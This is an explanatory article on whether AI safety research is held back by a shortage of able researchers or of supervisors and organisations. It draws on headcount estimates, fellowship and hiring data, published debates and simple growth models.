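# Is AI safety research short of talent or of institutions, and how do independent researchers find support?

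## What it means for a research field to have a bottleneck

AI safety research is the study of how to prevent advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, either by pursuing goals their developers didn't intend or through human misuse. It includes technical work, such as testing models for dangerous abilities or studying how they work internally, and non-technical work on policy and governance.

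McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that about 1,100 people worked full time in the field in 2025. People in the field disagree about what keeps it from growing faster. Beth Barnes, who founded the model-testing non-profit METR, told Business Insider in August 2026 that METR could raise the money it wanted but couldn't find enough people, even with salaries of up to $503,000 on offer. 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026) relayed the interview. After 23 interviews with hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025, MATS Research concluded that organisations lack senior researchers who can supervise junior ones, so promising candidates stay outside. MATS runs a fellowship, which is a paid programme, usually of about three months, in which a newcomer does a research project under an experienced mentor. Both organisations have a stake in the question,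 since METR was recruiting and MATS trains the juniors who need those supervisors.

People who say AI safety research is short of talent and people who say it is short of institutions are both making a claim about its bottleneck, the input that would add most to the field's useful output if there were a little more of it. Money can be essential to a field, and expensive to raise, without being its bottleneck, because a little more of something else might add more.

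Suppose a field has 200 trained candidates, enough experienced people to supervise 50 newcomers, and money for 80 salaries. Each candidate needs both a supervisor and a salary to work as a researcher, so the number of researchers is the smallest of the three figures, 50.

| Change | Candidates | Supervised places | Salaries | Researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 50 | 80 | 50 |
| Double the money | 200 | 50 | 160 | 50 |
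| Train 100 more candidates | 300 | 50 | 80 | 50 |
| Add ten places | 200 | 60 | 80 | 60 |
| Add fifty places | 200 | 100 | 80 | 80 |

Doubling the money adds no researchers, while adding ten places adds ten. In the last row, the bottleneck has moved to funding. With 80 places, the money for salaries runs out, so more supervisors would have no one to supervise. The field's absorptive capacity, the number of newcomers it can put to good use in a given time, starts at 50 however many people apply.

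Suppose a second field has 200 candidates with the same training as those in the first, but only 40 of them can do research of the standard the field needs. The result is min(40, 50, 80) = 40. The two fields look similar to an outsider because each has many rejected applicants, unspent money and few hires. The difference shows only when someone adds supervised places, since ten more would produce ten more researchers in the first field and none in the second. Much of the argument over talent and institutions is about which of these fields AI safety resembles, and counting applicants cannot settle that question.

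In practice, money can buy some of the other inputs, so the smallest of the three numbers doesn't strictly limit a field's size. Suppose that creating a supervised place costs three salaries on top of the newcomer's own, to draw a senior researcher away from other work, say, and to pay for management and an office. Each extra researcher then costs four salaries, so the original field could spend its 30 idle salaries on seven extra places and reach 57 researchers. Doubling its budget would take it to 77. *Why you should focus more on talent gaps, not funding gaps* (2015), by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, makes the general point that there is always some conversion rate between money and talent, but in a field short of talent the rate is poor or the conversion is slow.

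Raising pay to attract staff has a similar hidden cost. In its 2018 follow-up, *Think twice before talking about ‘talent gaps’*, 80,000 Hours imagined an organisation with ten equally paid staff that raises salaries by 10% to attract one more person. If everyone gets the rise, the existing ten together cost an extra full salary and the newcomer costs 1.1 times the old salary, so the eleventh employee costs about twice what each of the others used to cost. Some of the people an organisation wants would not join for more money, and others do not yet have the skills.

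### The steps from interest to a paid post

Newcomers to AI safety research pass through several selection stages, each controlled by different people. Most start with an introductory course or a university group, where the organisers decide who gets in. Expanding this stage costs little. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of the published evidence on hiring, reports that Kairos, which supports university groups, had only three employees until the spring of 2026.

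The next step is a project, such as a small experiment, a piece of code or a written argument. The newcomer controls this step, within the limits of savings, spare time and computing power. The project begins a track record of work that others can inspect, whether or not its author has credentials such as a degree or a post at a known institution.

At the fellowship stage, other people's capacity starts to limit how many researchers can advance. Programme staff screen the applications, mentors say how many people they can take and of what kind, and funders decide how large the programme can be. Formal barriers are low. Larkin (2026), in *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map*, listed entry routes for outsiders and found that most require neither a doctorate nor earlier publications in machine learning. Timing and competition are bigger obstacles. Programmes run once or twice a year with short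 application windows, and by October 2026 many of the coming winter's cohorts had already closed. Many fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants.

After a fellowship, a researcher seeks either a job, which a hiring manager controls, or a grant. Independent researchers, who work without an employer or university, apply to a grantmaker, who judges applications for a funder and recommends which to fund. Hiring managers told MATS Research that the shortage of supervisors makes them extremely selective. Fellowships and jobs are therefore partly limited by the same shortage, because the senior researchers who could mentor fellows are also the ones who would have to manage new employees. Expanding introductory courses adds applicants without adding supervisors.

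This sequence fits technical research best. In policy work, a government may require citizenship, a security clearance or a particular degree, and the job may exist only in Washington or Brussels. Generalists, who run operations, programmes or organisations and do no research, have even fewer routes into the field. Fellowships select mostly for research skill, so *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* identifies personal connections as a generalist's most promising way in.

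### How the dispute began

The debate developed in effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. Many early members chose "earning to give", which meant taking a well-paid job and donating much of the salary. 80,000 Hours said in 2015 that the movement's preoccupation with money was one of its more serious mistakes. It proposed that a cause is short of a type of talent if adding a paid worker with that talent would produce much more progress than adding the worker's salary in funding.

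AI safety was one of 80,000 Hours' examples of a talent bottleneck. Elon Musk had just given $10 million for research through the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit. The foundation Open Philanthropy had added about $1 million, which it judged enough to fund the remaining good proposals. Two research institutes, at Oxford and Cambridge, had won large academic grants but might not be able to fill their posts. Other wealthy donors were willing to give but saw too few researchers to fund. 80,000 Hours doubted that higher salaries would help much, because the skills took years to acquire and few people were interested.

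By this test, the field of 200 candidates is short of talent, specifically supervisors. A supervisor who opens three new places adds three researchers, while the same supervisor's salary, given as cash, adds none at first. A 201st trained candidate also adds none, because 150 people with the right training are already without a post. The shortage of supervisors can therefore be described either as "we cannot find the people" or as "there are not enough institutions to take people in".

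Many readers took "talent gap" to mean that any able person would be welcome. In 2018 80,000 Hours accepted part of the blame for the confusion and withdrew the general phrase. It argued instead that fields lack specific skills. In AI, the people needed included machine-learning researchers who could do field-defining work and also understood the safety problem, and operations staff who could run a non-profit of under 50 people. Narrower needs are harder to fill, so a shortage can be evidence that most people cannot easily help. Jobs can also remain hard to get during a shortage. If a typical hiring round accepts between 1% and 10% of applicants, an employer willing to accept three times the usual share still rejects at least 70%. 80,000 Hours added that an organisation might also lack management, coordination or good ideas about what to do, and noted that several organisations in its 2018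 survey reported being short of neither money nor skills.

*After one year of applying for EA jobs*, an early 2019 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, illustrates the problem. Its pseudonymous writer, a German medical graduate, had ranked 16th among about 6,000 medical students and published eight peer-reviewed papers, but applied for 20 positions in twelve months and received no offer. The hours listed for the applications total nearly 300, and employers paid for some of that time in only four cases.

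People often cite the post as shorthand for the whole complaint, so its details matter. The applicant dropped out of three of the 20 hiring processes, one employer decided to hire nobody, and another never replied. Hardly any of the jobs involved technical AI safety research; most were in grantmaking, operations, community building or general research on the long-term future. The post is persuasive evidence that capable people didn't get jobs, but it cannot show whether employers had too few positions or had found someone better.

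Another applicant replied that they had spent about 101 hours on applications in 2018 and won a place on an Oxford research programme that had rejected the first writer. The successful applicant credited more than $10,000 in savings and the option of moving back in with well-off parents, and suspected that the system was losing people with less financial security. If so, part of the talent shortage that employers saw was a shortage of people who could afford a long search. In March 2019, another forum post argued that the real constraint was vetting, the capacity to judge people and projects.

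### How many people work in AI safety

Headcounts matter here because a field can take in only so many newcomers per existing member. McAleese listed 70 technical organisations, 67 of them active, and estimated that the active ones had 604 full-time equivalents in September 2025 (two half-time workers count as one). A second list, of 49 organisations in policy, governance and advocacy, came to 500 full-time equivalents. Curves fitted to the data gave yearly growth of 24% in the number of technical organisations, 21% in their staff, and about 30% on the non-technical side.

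More than half of the technical organisations in McAleese's table have five people or fewer, and a team of three has little room to supervise a trainee.

The figures are rough estimates. McAleese based them on each organisation's team page, LinkedIn and published work, and called the result an "intuitive guess". The fitted curves also give every organisation its present size in every year since it was founded, so Google DeepMind appears with 30 safety staff in 2010. One reader who remembered 2015 thought the field had at most 30 people then, compared with roughly 50 in the model, and McAleese agreed that the model was too high. Overcounting the early years makes growth look slower than it was. McAleese had estimated that there were 300 technical staff in 2022, and an increase from 300 to about 600 in three years is growth of 26% a year. The estimate for the whole field rose from 400 to 1,100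 over the same period, or 40% a year, though some of that increase comes from organisations the earlier count had missed.

Another reader noticed that each revision had raised the figures for past years and inferred that the true current total was probably 50% to 100% higher, or about 900 to 1,200 technical staff. The table lists 40 people at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI, and McAleese conceded that these might be underestimates, particularly where staff divide their time between safety and other work. The table also leaves out most university researchers who study the same problems without calling their work AI safety.

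Newer numbers are surprisingly scarce. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, a Bloomberg column from March, Olson (2026) roughly estimated that the AI companies' safety staff might fit on a single transatlantic flight. A large airliner seats a few hundred people, so this comparison, though meant to alarm, allows for considerably more staff than McAleese found at the companies. The two may not be counting the same jobs.

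In the spring of 2026 MATS paid a contractor to map every organisation in the field, with its headcount and yearly spending. *AI Safety Ecosystem Research* (2026), the contractor's notes, leaves the results for MATS to publish but explains why the task is hard. One funder held senior positions at four organisations and could easily have been counted four times. Contractors, including the author, were missing from the headcounts. Some organisations spend only part of their effort on AI safety. Non-Trivial, a programme for young researchers, gives it an estimated 10% to 25%, and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative handles money and expenses for research groups of several kinds. The contractor also found many websites that people had built in a weekend and then abandoned.

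One employer, METR, seems to have grown slowly despite saying it has the money to become many times larger. McAleese put it at 31 people in September 2025, and the 金融界 report gave 35 in August 2026, although the counts come from different methods.

### What the published evidence on hiring covers

*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* is the most useful guide to the rest of the evidence. In late April 2026, its author gathered every post and document they could find from about the previous three years on hiring needs and training routes, leaving out those that seemed dated, unreliable or repetitive. Five interviews with senior operations professionals, some unpublished data and informal conversations supplemented these sources. The author concludes that the field is short of several kinds of people: senior researchers and research managers on the technical side, experienced generalists, grantmakers,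 and probably leaders, although the author found only anecdotal evidence on leaders and founders.

The author had been around AI safety for four months and asked more experienced people to check the draft. More seriously, as the author also points out, the review relies heavily on a few people and organisations that publish a great deal. The section on grantmaking draws largely on posts by staff of Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), and the rest draws largely on MATS and Ryan Kidd of MATS. Kidd also supplied data for McAleese's count, and MATS paid for the 2026 mapping and ran the 23 interviews about supervisors. Agreement among these sources is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. MATS sees more of the junior end of the field than almost anyone, but it also has a direct interest in what people believe the field needs.

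The review found almost nothing public about what policy organisations want from applicants, nothing on hiring at foundations other than Coefficient Giving, and no reasonably reliable count of the people working full time on AI safety in 2026.

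## The view that able researchers are scarce

People who think AI safety is mainly limited by a shortage of able researchers believe it resembles the second imaginary field above, where only 40 of the 200 trained candidates were good enough.

People who hold this view argue that a small share of researchers produces most of the valuable work in any difficult subject. They think AI safety is harder than most subjects because nobody yet knows how to frame some of its central problems, and few people can make progress without a frame. In their view, extra researchers of middling ability therefore add little, and may do harm if they draw money and attention to work that only looks like progress.

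### How unequal research output is

In *How much does performance differ between people?* (2021), Max Daniel and Benjamin Todd review the evidence on how much people in the same job differ in output. They report that in simpler jobs, such as cook or mail carrier, the top 1% of workers account for 3% to 3.7% of total output. In more skewed fields, including scientific citations, startup valuations and media sales, the share ranges from 4% to more than 80%. In a group of 100, the best person would produce about four times as much as the average of the others at a 4% share, and about 400 times as much at 80%.

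Recruiters also need to predict who will do well. In science they partly can, since past citations predict future citations and prizes, and scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad predict later success in mathematics. Daniel and Todd still thought it was often reasonable to act as if expert performance differs in large, predictable ways. But their review left them slightly less confident that extreme differences are widespread, and they thought the usual arguments for such differences were too hasty.

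Citations probably exaggerate the differences between researchers. One reader of the review pointed out that researchers tend to cite the best paper even when the next best is nearly as good. Another argued that if a funder backs someone slightly below the best, the work is probably not much worse, and the best person can still build on it.

Pay has the same weakness as a measure. Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026) estimates that star researchers at the leading AI companies earn more than $30 million a year, over ten times what most of their colleagues are paid. Small differences in ability could produce this gap, because one person's improvement to a model reaches all its users and several good researchers can't easily replace an excellent one. In Epoch AI's illustration, a company can run ten large experiments at a time. A star gets insights from three of them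 and a very good researcher from two. Hiring more very good researchers doesn't help much, because they get the same two insights.

This example supports the scarcity view better than the pay figures do, since it shows how a slightly better researcher could be irreplaceable. But it depends on the very good researchers all finding the same insights. If two of them found different ones, they would have four between them, more than the star. Epoch AI knows of no good way to measure researcher quality, so it is hard to say which assumption is closer to the truth.

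### Wentworth's post-mortem

The most forceful version of the argument about AI safety concerns alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. In *The Field of AI Alignment*, a post-mortem of the field published in December 2024, the alignment researcher John Wentworth argues that most alignment researchers choose problems because they are easy, like a drunk who looks for his keys under a streetlight because that is where he can see. Wentworth takes this as given, linking to other posts for the evidence, and discusses how the field got there.

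The explanation starts with two invented newcomers, recent computer science graduates of a mid-tier university, who each spend a few months on a fellowship or small grant. Alice tries to find a way to make an AI system reveal what it knows even when someone has tampered with the sensors that humans rely on. She learns why the problem is hard, correctly concludes that she is getting nowhere, and moves to technical work on governance. Bob works on debate, a proposal in which AI systems argue against each other to help a human judge. He produces some small results and feels he is making progress, so he continues, and funders keep supporting him. His results are easy to see, but whether they have made catastrophe less likely is very hard to measure. If this happens to enough newcomers, most of the people who stay will be working on easy problems, whether or not those problems matter.

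Wentworth thought AI companies add to the effect, because a chief executive who wants to be first to build powerful AI will favour whichever safety theory is most compatible with racing. He also thought newcomers avoid hard problems. They see nowhere to start, switch within seconds to something easier, and then find reasons why the easier problem is worthwhile.

On this view, the field needs people who can see where to start, and Wentworth blamed its recruitment for failing to find them. He believed most newcomers came through effective altruism clubs at universities, which attract "pretty standard STEM majors from pretty standard schools". He thought the work required someone at roughly the level of a physics postdoc, though credentials didn't matter in themselves, and he has only an undergraduate degree. He had tried training people and concluded that nothing replaces years of technical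 study. He wanted the field to recruit physicists and let them form a mostly separate community so they wouldn't pick up the field's existing habits.

In replies to *The Field of AI Alignment*, MATS disputed its account of recruitment. Undergraduates made up only about 20% of the participants in MATS's last four or so programmes, and about half of those it accepted were working professionals. Student groups came sixth among its main sources of applicants, behind personal recommendations, posts on X, introductory courses, the forum LessWrong and 80,000 Hours. MATS Research had earlier described its median participant as a master's or doctoral student in machine learning, computer science, mathematics or physics. These figures weaken the claim about student clubs more than the claim about ability, because Wentworth doesn't think a doctorate in machine learning gives the same general technical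 skill as one in physics.

The researcher Leo Gao objected that most work in any field is poor, and that fields advance anyway because a few people do good work. Wentworth agreed, but said that in alignment the poor work also attracts the most followers. Gao answered that the same had been true of AI research. He said many academics disliked GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and hardly anyone noticed the paper on how such models improve with scale, yet both turned out to matter enormously. Wentworth also conceded that interpretability, the study of how models work internally, might plausibly solve the core problems if the field had about ten times as long as it seemed to have, even though 90% of interpretability work was poor.

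Other critics defended choosing tractable problems, because theorists disagree about which problems are the hard ones and a brilliant person who ignores tractability may spend years on the wrong question. One critic guessed that stubborn persistence had done as much harm in alignment as streetlighting. A more favourable reviewer liked the account of flinching and the recruiting pipeline, but thought researchers could also do great work by following their curiosity and research taste (the ability to choose promising questions and drop poor ones without being told).

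It is also unclear which ability is supposed to be rare. One commenter doubted that it was raw intelligence and suggested independent judgement, creativity and a willingness to stay confused for years. Wentworth replied that he had picked physicists mainly because they know a lot of applied mathematics, most of which a motivated person could in principle learn alone. If so, the supply of able researchers can grow, though it would take years.

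Another reader asked whether anyone had checked that physics postdocs make progress on these problems rather than just spend longer on them. Wentworth's evidence was his own experience, particularly of the people at ILIAD, a theory conference. Among the physicists who commented, one was a doctoral student who wanted to work on alignment but knew of no route except MATS, and worried that it would lead to exactly the work Wentworth was criticising. Another, with a Cambridge doctorate in string field theory, invited offers of funding. Two commenters are weak evidence, but they seem like the people Wentworth wanted to recruit, and they lacked a way into the field.

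### Whether able researchers add up

In 2023 Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the field's oldest organisations, argued that alignment researchers don't "stack", meaning that four times as many highly skilled people wouldn't finish the job in about a quarter of the time. He said that people with an intuition that could lead to a solution are rare, and that each new one tends to start on a different approach. He had tried several ways of getting capable research leaders to work on the same approach, and failed. He thought assistants and operations staff might double the speed of a researcher with such an intuition, but not much more.

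Soares used a deliberately crude model in which every visionary's approach succeeds after exactly 30 years, so the first success comes 30 years after the first visionary started, however many others join. One reader replied that research times are uncertain. Each researcher's time to success might instead be random, averaging 30 years, with the same chance of a breakthrough every year (an exponential distribution). The chance that one researcher is still unsuccessful after *t* years is then e^(−*t*/30). The chance that *n* independent researchers are all still unsuccessful is e^(−*nt*/30), so the average wait for the first success is 30/*n* years, the same as with perfect stacking. Others thought that any approach needs some minimum time. If that minimum is 15 years, followed by a random wait averaging 15 more, the expected time to the first success is 15 + 15/*n* years.

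| Able researchers | Exactly 30 years each | Random, averaging 30 years | Random, averaging 30 years, minimum 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 3 | 30 | 10 | 20 |
| 10 | 30 | 3 | 16.5 |
| 30 | 30 | 1 | 15.5 |

The table gives the expected number of years until somebody succeeds. It assumes that every approach would work eventually, which is generous.

Soares's argument supports the scarcity view's claim that the right people are rare, but in his model finding more of them doesn't help, so the bottleneck would be time. Able researchers are a bottleneck only if their chances of success are random and largely independent, as in the replies. Soares has also said that many people can observe the behaviour of existing AI systems in parallel, so his argument applies least to that kind of work.

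Readers made two complaints about institutions. Some thought the field was partly to blame for researchers' work not adding up, because academic journals make researchers build on earlier results, while readers of online forums reward people who invent their own framework. Another said that good researchers shouldn't expect to be good project managers, and that a few failed attempts at coordination are normal.

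### Empty places and missing proposals

Fellowships provide more concrete evidence. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports that many of them accept fewer people than they have room for. It also identifies roughly 15 to 20 fellowships in policy and governance, most of them with plenty of applicants, and reports that at least a few of these left places empty too. It suggests that programmes may struggle to find people who meet the basic requirements. These findings come from the author's own research, which was unpublished at the time, and the paper doesn't say how many places went unfilled.

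Unfilled places on a fellowship programme are weaker evidence for the scarcity view than they first appear. A programme that has 1,000 applicants and fills 30 of its 40 places would rather leave ten places empty than admit any of the other 970. But each fellow takes up a mentor's time, and experienced supervisors are in short supply, so a mentor may turn down someone who could do useful research with a lot of help.

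Places also tend to be tied to particular mentors. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* puts a typical cohort at about 120 fellows and 100 mentors. Until summer 2026, each research stream reviewed its own applications. The Pivotal fellowship tells applicants that a strong match with a specific mentor can often matter more than their overall background. One mentor may therefore find nobody suitable and leave a place empty while another turns away several excellent people. The applicant pool may also be weak because the programme advertised in the wrong places, or hurried reviewers may have missed good people.

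*How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* (2026) starts from the opposite complaint, that far more people apply than programmes can accept. Able researchers could still be scarce, since few of those applicants may meet the programmes' standard. A better test would be to admit some applicants who fall just short of that standard and see how their research turns out.

The other piece of evidence comes from Peter Favaloro, who worked on technical AI safety grants at Open Philanthropy. Favaloro wrote in a forum comment that when the foundation tried to find out what it was missing, staff were "somewhat surprised at how few excellent, shovel-ready" grants they found. Because staff had gone looking, this reflects more than a shortage of applications. The foundation had made a similar judgement in 2015.

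However, the surprise appears in brackets in a comment mainly about something else. Favaloro was answering the criticism that Open Philanthropy had given technical AI safety surprisingly little support, and he agreed that a shortage of grantmaking capacity had held back its grants for a year or two. The foundation had not yet published its planned open call for applications, and people have less reason to prepare a proposal when no one has asked for one. "Shovel-ready" also excludes a capable researcher who has no written plan or organisation to receive the money. The comment is fair evidence that excellent proposals were not piling up unread, but weak evidence about how many people could have written one.

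### What should happen if the view is right

If able researchers are scarce, a good fellowship that doubled in size would add fellows who did clearly worse research, even under equally good mentors, and a funder that doubled its budget would be paying for clearly worse proposals. People who think supervisors are the bottleneck expect the extra fellows to do about as well as the existing ones, because equally able applicants are already waiting. Those who blame grantmaking expect more good proposals to appear once more people are looking for them. Someone who accepts Wentworth's argument would also spend money differently, searching physics and mathematics departments for a few unusual people before paying for another introductory course.

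If fellows' results decline somewhat as a programme grows, that is weak evidence that able researchers are scarce. Any programme that ranks its applicants takes the best first, and a growing one may also have to use less experienced mentors, who could lower results on their own. A better test is to compare the highest- and lowest-ranked fellows under the same mentor. If able researchers are scarce, the lowest-ranked fellows should do much worse.

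The limited evidence doesn't show that the standard of researchers falls as fellowships expand. Pivotal grew from 15 places in 2024 to 38 in 2025, and one forum commenter's rough guess was that the standard of the last person admitted had stayed about the same, because interest had grown too. But this was an impression of the people admitted and didn't measure their research. A much larger test is under way in 2026, when *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* expects 2,000 to 2,500 people to complete research fellowships, about twice McAleese's estimate of everyone working full time in the field a year earlier.

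## The view that supervisors and organisations are scarce

People who blame institutions think AI safety resembles the first imaginary field, which had plenty of trained candidates and too few supervisors. They can accept that researchers differ in ability, but they also think there are too few organisations to employ the capable people the field turns away. Training supervisors and building organisations both take years, so neither shortage disappears when more people apply.

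### Why employers want people who need little supervision

The main evidence is the 23 interviews that MATS Research held in the last quarter of 2025. John Teichman of MATS conducted them all and wrote the analysis. MATS chose the organisations from its own knowledge of the field, and they included funders, think tanks, AI companies, non-profits, for-profit safety firms and government bodies. Most interviews were about technical work, so the conclusions about policy jobs rest on a smaller sample. MATS calls the result a synthesis of impressions and doesn't say how many interviewees named supervision as their main problem.

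The interviewees said a senior researcher can supervise only a few juniors before the quality of supervision drops, even if the organisation has money for more. An organisation that can't train people has to hire those who need little training, usually experienced researchers who can set their own direction. It also has to avoid weak hires, because they take up supervision that someone else needed. Employers therefore give more weight to having worked with a candidate, or to a strong recommendation from a colleague they trust, than to credentials, interviews or publications. A capable newcomer who has never worked with anyone in the field can't offer either.

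A shortage of supervisors didn't explain every unfilled post. Some larger organisations had staff with time to supervise but couldn't hire because of internal limits on headcount. AI companies also tend to give their own engineers the jobs that turn safety research into working products. Those jobs require years of software experience, and nobody outside the companies can study the work.

Most of the remedies the interviewees proposed would help employers choose juniors or would prepare juniors better. Some wanted longer trials, because a three-month fellowship is often too short to tell an independent researcher from one who does well only under close supervision. Others wanted a four-week work trial, which would produce less research but let them assess four or five times as many people. Mentors could write structured evaluations of each fellow's research taste, speed, communication and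 independence. One interviewee complained that ordinary academic references are of little use because "every professor says their students are brilliant". Technical fellows could practise on large shared codebases, and policy fellows could work in congressional offices, think tanks or agencies. Interviewees also proposed a broader education in strategy, including forecasting and the economics of computing power.

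None of these proposals directly creates a senior researcher, but they could ease the shortage, because a supervisor can take on more people if each needs less help.

### Connectors, Iterators and Amplifiers

MATS had done a similar exercise in winter and spring 2024, with 31 anonymous interviews of 30 minutes to two hours. *Talent needs of technical AI safety teams* (2024) sorted researchers into three rough types. Connectors think up new research directions and link theory to experiments. Iterators run experiments quickly and use each result to choose the next. Amplifiers understand the research well enough to do it but are most useful as managers and communicators.

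| Type of work | Who was most in demand in 2024 |
|---|---|
| Safety teams at leading AI companies | Iterators, then Amplifiers |
| Technical organisations with fewer than 10 staff | Iterators, then machine-learning engineers |
| Technical organisations with 10 to 30 staff | Amplifiers, then Iterators |
| Independent research | Iterators, then Connectors |

Most small organisations had grown up around one Connector's idea and didn't want a second Connector. Their founders could usually manage a handful of people, but organisations approaching 20 staff badly needed managers. The last row reflects the preferences of funders, who said they had plenty of talented independent applicants but wanted more proposals in a few established research directions and fewer in speculative new ones.

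One reader objected that asking existing organisations how many Connectors they need is like asking a company how many chief executives it wants. An organisation that doesn't exist yet can't advertise a vacancy, so employer surveys probably understate the need for people who could start one.

In the discussion under the 2024 report, one writer made a rough estimate that a manager makes room for five to ten more Iterators and is responsible for about half of the team's output. That would make a manager worth 2.5 to 5 employees if the organisation couldn't otherwise have hired the team. A member of Anthropic's interpretability team thought the report put too much emphasis on Iterators. That team had just described managers as its most important hire and expected management capacity to limit its growth.

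The report's writer replied that Anthropic would probably loosen its requirements if the shortage became severe, as Google DeepMind had done by separating people managers from research leads. Part of the supervisor shortage may therefore come from how employers define the job, because people who can both manage staff and direct their research are much rarer than people who can do one of the two.

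By late 2025, technical organisations still mostly wanted Iterators, and demand for Amplifiers was growing. Most of the people MATS Research interviewed expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI took over routine experiments. MATS told a reader that it hadn't formally checked how well the 2024 findings had held up.

### How fast supervision can grow

Suppose each senior researcher supervises three juniors, and a tenth of the juniors become senior each year. A field with 100 seniors then has 300 juniors. After a year 30 of them have become senior, so 130 seniors can supervise 390 juniors. If *S* is the number of seniors, the number a year later is

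*S* + 0.1 × 3*S* = 1.3*S*.

Capacity grows by 30% a year, so it doubles in about 2.6 years. In the first year the field has room for 120 newcomers, however many people apply. Of these, 30 replace the promoted juniors and 90 work under the new seniors.

More generally, if each senior supervises *k* juniors, and each year a share *p* of juniors become senior and a share *q* of seniors leave, capacity grows at a rate of *kp* − *q* per year.

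| Juniors per senior | Juniors promoted each year | Seniors leaving each year | Yearly growth | Years to double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10% | 0% | 30% | 2.6 |
| 3 | 10% | 10% | 20% | 3.8 |
| 4 | 10% | 0% | 40% | 2.1 |
| 5 | 10% | 0% | 50% | 1.7 |
| 3 | 20% | 0% | 60% | 1.5 |

Small changes to the inputs make a large difference, but the inputs affect one another. If a senior with five juniors teaches each of them less, so that only 6% become senior each year instead of 10%, growth falls back to 30%.

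McAleese estimates that 1,100 people worked full-time in AI safety in 2025. If there were three juniors to every senior, that would mean 275 seniors and 825 juniors, with room for about 330 newcomers a year. At least 2,000 people are expected to finish research fellowships in 2026, or roughly six for each place. Some of them will return to their degrees or do another fellowship rather than take a job straight away, and the estimate of 1,100 is probably too low. But even if it were doubled, there would be about three fellows for each place.

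The three-to-one ratio and the 10% promotion rate are only illustrations. Actual growth seems a little slower than 30%. Ryan Kidd of MATS, in *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025), put annual growth in research talent that goes on to work in the field at 25%, and McAleese put annual growth in technical staff at 21%. Those rates are consistent with a shortage of supervisors, but a shortage of money or good candidates could produce them just as easily.

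Some of Kidd's other figures seem to count against the claim that mentors are the bottleneck. Applications to mentor at MATS, the best-known fellowship, were growing by 50% a year, twice as fast as the number of researchers entering the field. MATS accepted every mentor who applied in summer 2022, but only 27% of those who applied for winter 2026.

Many of the mentors MATS rejected may have been inexperienced, or may have proposed projects that MATS thought unimportant. Mentoring a fellow for three months is also a much smaller commitment than managing an employee for years, so a field could have enough mentors for its fellowships but too few managers for its jobs. If most of the rejected mentors could have supervised a fellow well, the shortage is at least partly one of places on programmes.

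The model also assumes that the field trains all its own seniors. If 20 experienced researchers from universities or industry had joined the field's 100 seniors during the year, capacity would have grown by 50% instead of 30%. Such recruits may need time to learn the subject before they can supervise others, but recruiting them is quicker than waiting for juniors to be ready.

### Hobbhahn's case for more organisations

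Supervisors need somewhere to work, and existing organisations may not expand fast enough to employ them or the people they could supervise. Marius Hobbhahn's *There should be more AI safety orgs* (2023) is the best-known statement of this argument. Hobbhahn had recently founded Apollo Research, a safety research organisation, and acknowledged that this made him biased. He thought Apollo's hiring round at the time had by itself attracted enough good applicants to start a handful of new organisations.

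His best guess was that the field had between two and 20 times as many able people as places. The lower figure roughly covered people who could contribute within a month of starting, and the higher one those who could do so within six months, given decent mentoring. He had no solid method for either figure and relied on his impressions of Apollo's applicants, of people whom fellowships and AI companies had rejected, and of conversations with other employers. The higher figure also depends on mentoring that other people say is missing. Most of the gap between the two figures consists of people who would need a supervisor, and a new organisation can employ them only if it has one.

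Hobbhahn agreed that mentoring was a huge bottleneck but thought the field could produce mentors much faster. He argued that many fairly junior people would already be good mentors, especially those who had managed staff in other industries. Other capable mentors worked at large AI companies, where they had good pay, computing power and colleagues, and little reason to take on newcomers. A new organisation would give both groups a place to supervise. It wouldn't need an original research agenda at first, because its staff could spend a year repeating and extending other people's work.

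He also wanted the field to grow very fast. If making AI safe is about as hard as the Manhattan Project, which employed 130,000 people, or the Apollo programme, which employed 400,000, a field of 100 to 500 people would have to grow about a thousandfold. He expected transformative AI by 2033 or earlier, so he favoured growing tenfold every two years, or 216% a year. With three juniors to each senior, 72% of juniors would have to become senior every year. Even growing tenfold every four years, which he thought a handful of existing organisations could manage, would require 26%. His plan therefore depends on people becoming supervisors much earlier than they do now. The comparison with the two projects is loose, because much of their workforce built and operated things and did no research.

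Considering what would be lost if a new organisation failed, Hobbhahn thought that most of its staff would otherwise not be working on AI safety at all, and that they could take their new skills to another employer if it closed. This is fairly persuasive for the junior staff but less so for the founder. A senior researcher who leaves three juniors at one organisation to supervise three at another adds no supervisory capacity. A new organisation adds capacity when its founder previously supervised nobody, comes from another field, or starts supervising sooner than an employer would have allowed.

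Readers disagreed about whether existing organisations should grow instead. One had assumed they should, because they already had managers and systems, but changed their mind after talking to people who worked there. Bigger organisations turned out to be harder to manage and slower to change direction, and one team's mistakes could damage the reputation of the others. Another thought more independent organisations would bring more conflict, more leaks of dangerous information and more accidental contributions to AI capabilities. That reader wanted new teams to be led by existing organisations.

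The officer in charge of technical AI safety grants at Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, replied that the foundation was open to funding new organisations but set a higher bar for them. It was more willing to pay for someone's doctorate or career change than to pay the same person to start an organisation. In its experience, seed grants often led to complications, particularly when the founders were young and inexperienced.

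Another reply came from a data scientist who had led a team and managed large training runs in industry. After a year and a half of independent research and many rejections, they were tired of working alone and had enough ideas to occupy several employees. According to a later edit, the discussion led to a good position. This is only one example, but in this case the usual hiring process had failed to match an experienced candidate with a suitable employer.

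### Are founders undervalued?

Two years after Hobbhahn's post, Kidd argued that the field discourages people from starting organisations. Researchers get more status, better pay and easier access to offices and advisers than founders, so people who could do either job usually choose research. Kidd also suspected that the cautious, theoretical temperament that makes people worry about AI is uncommon among entrepreneurs. Grantmakers had sometimes deliberately held back the growth of young organisations, and an influential 2022 memo had warned that building a mass movement would lower the quality of the field. Meanwhile, the leading AI companies doubled or tripled in size each year.

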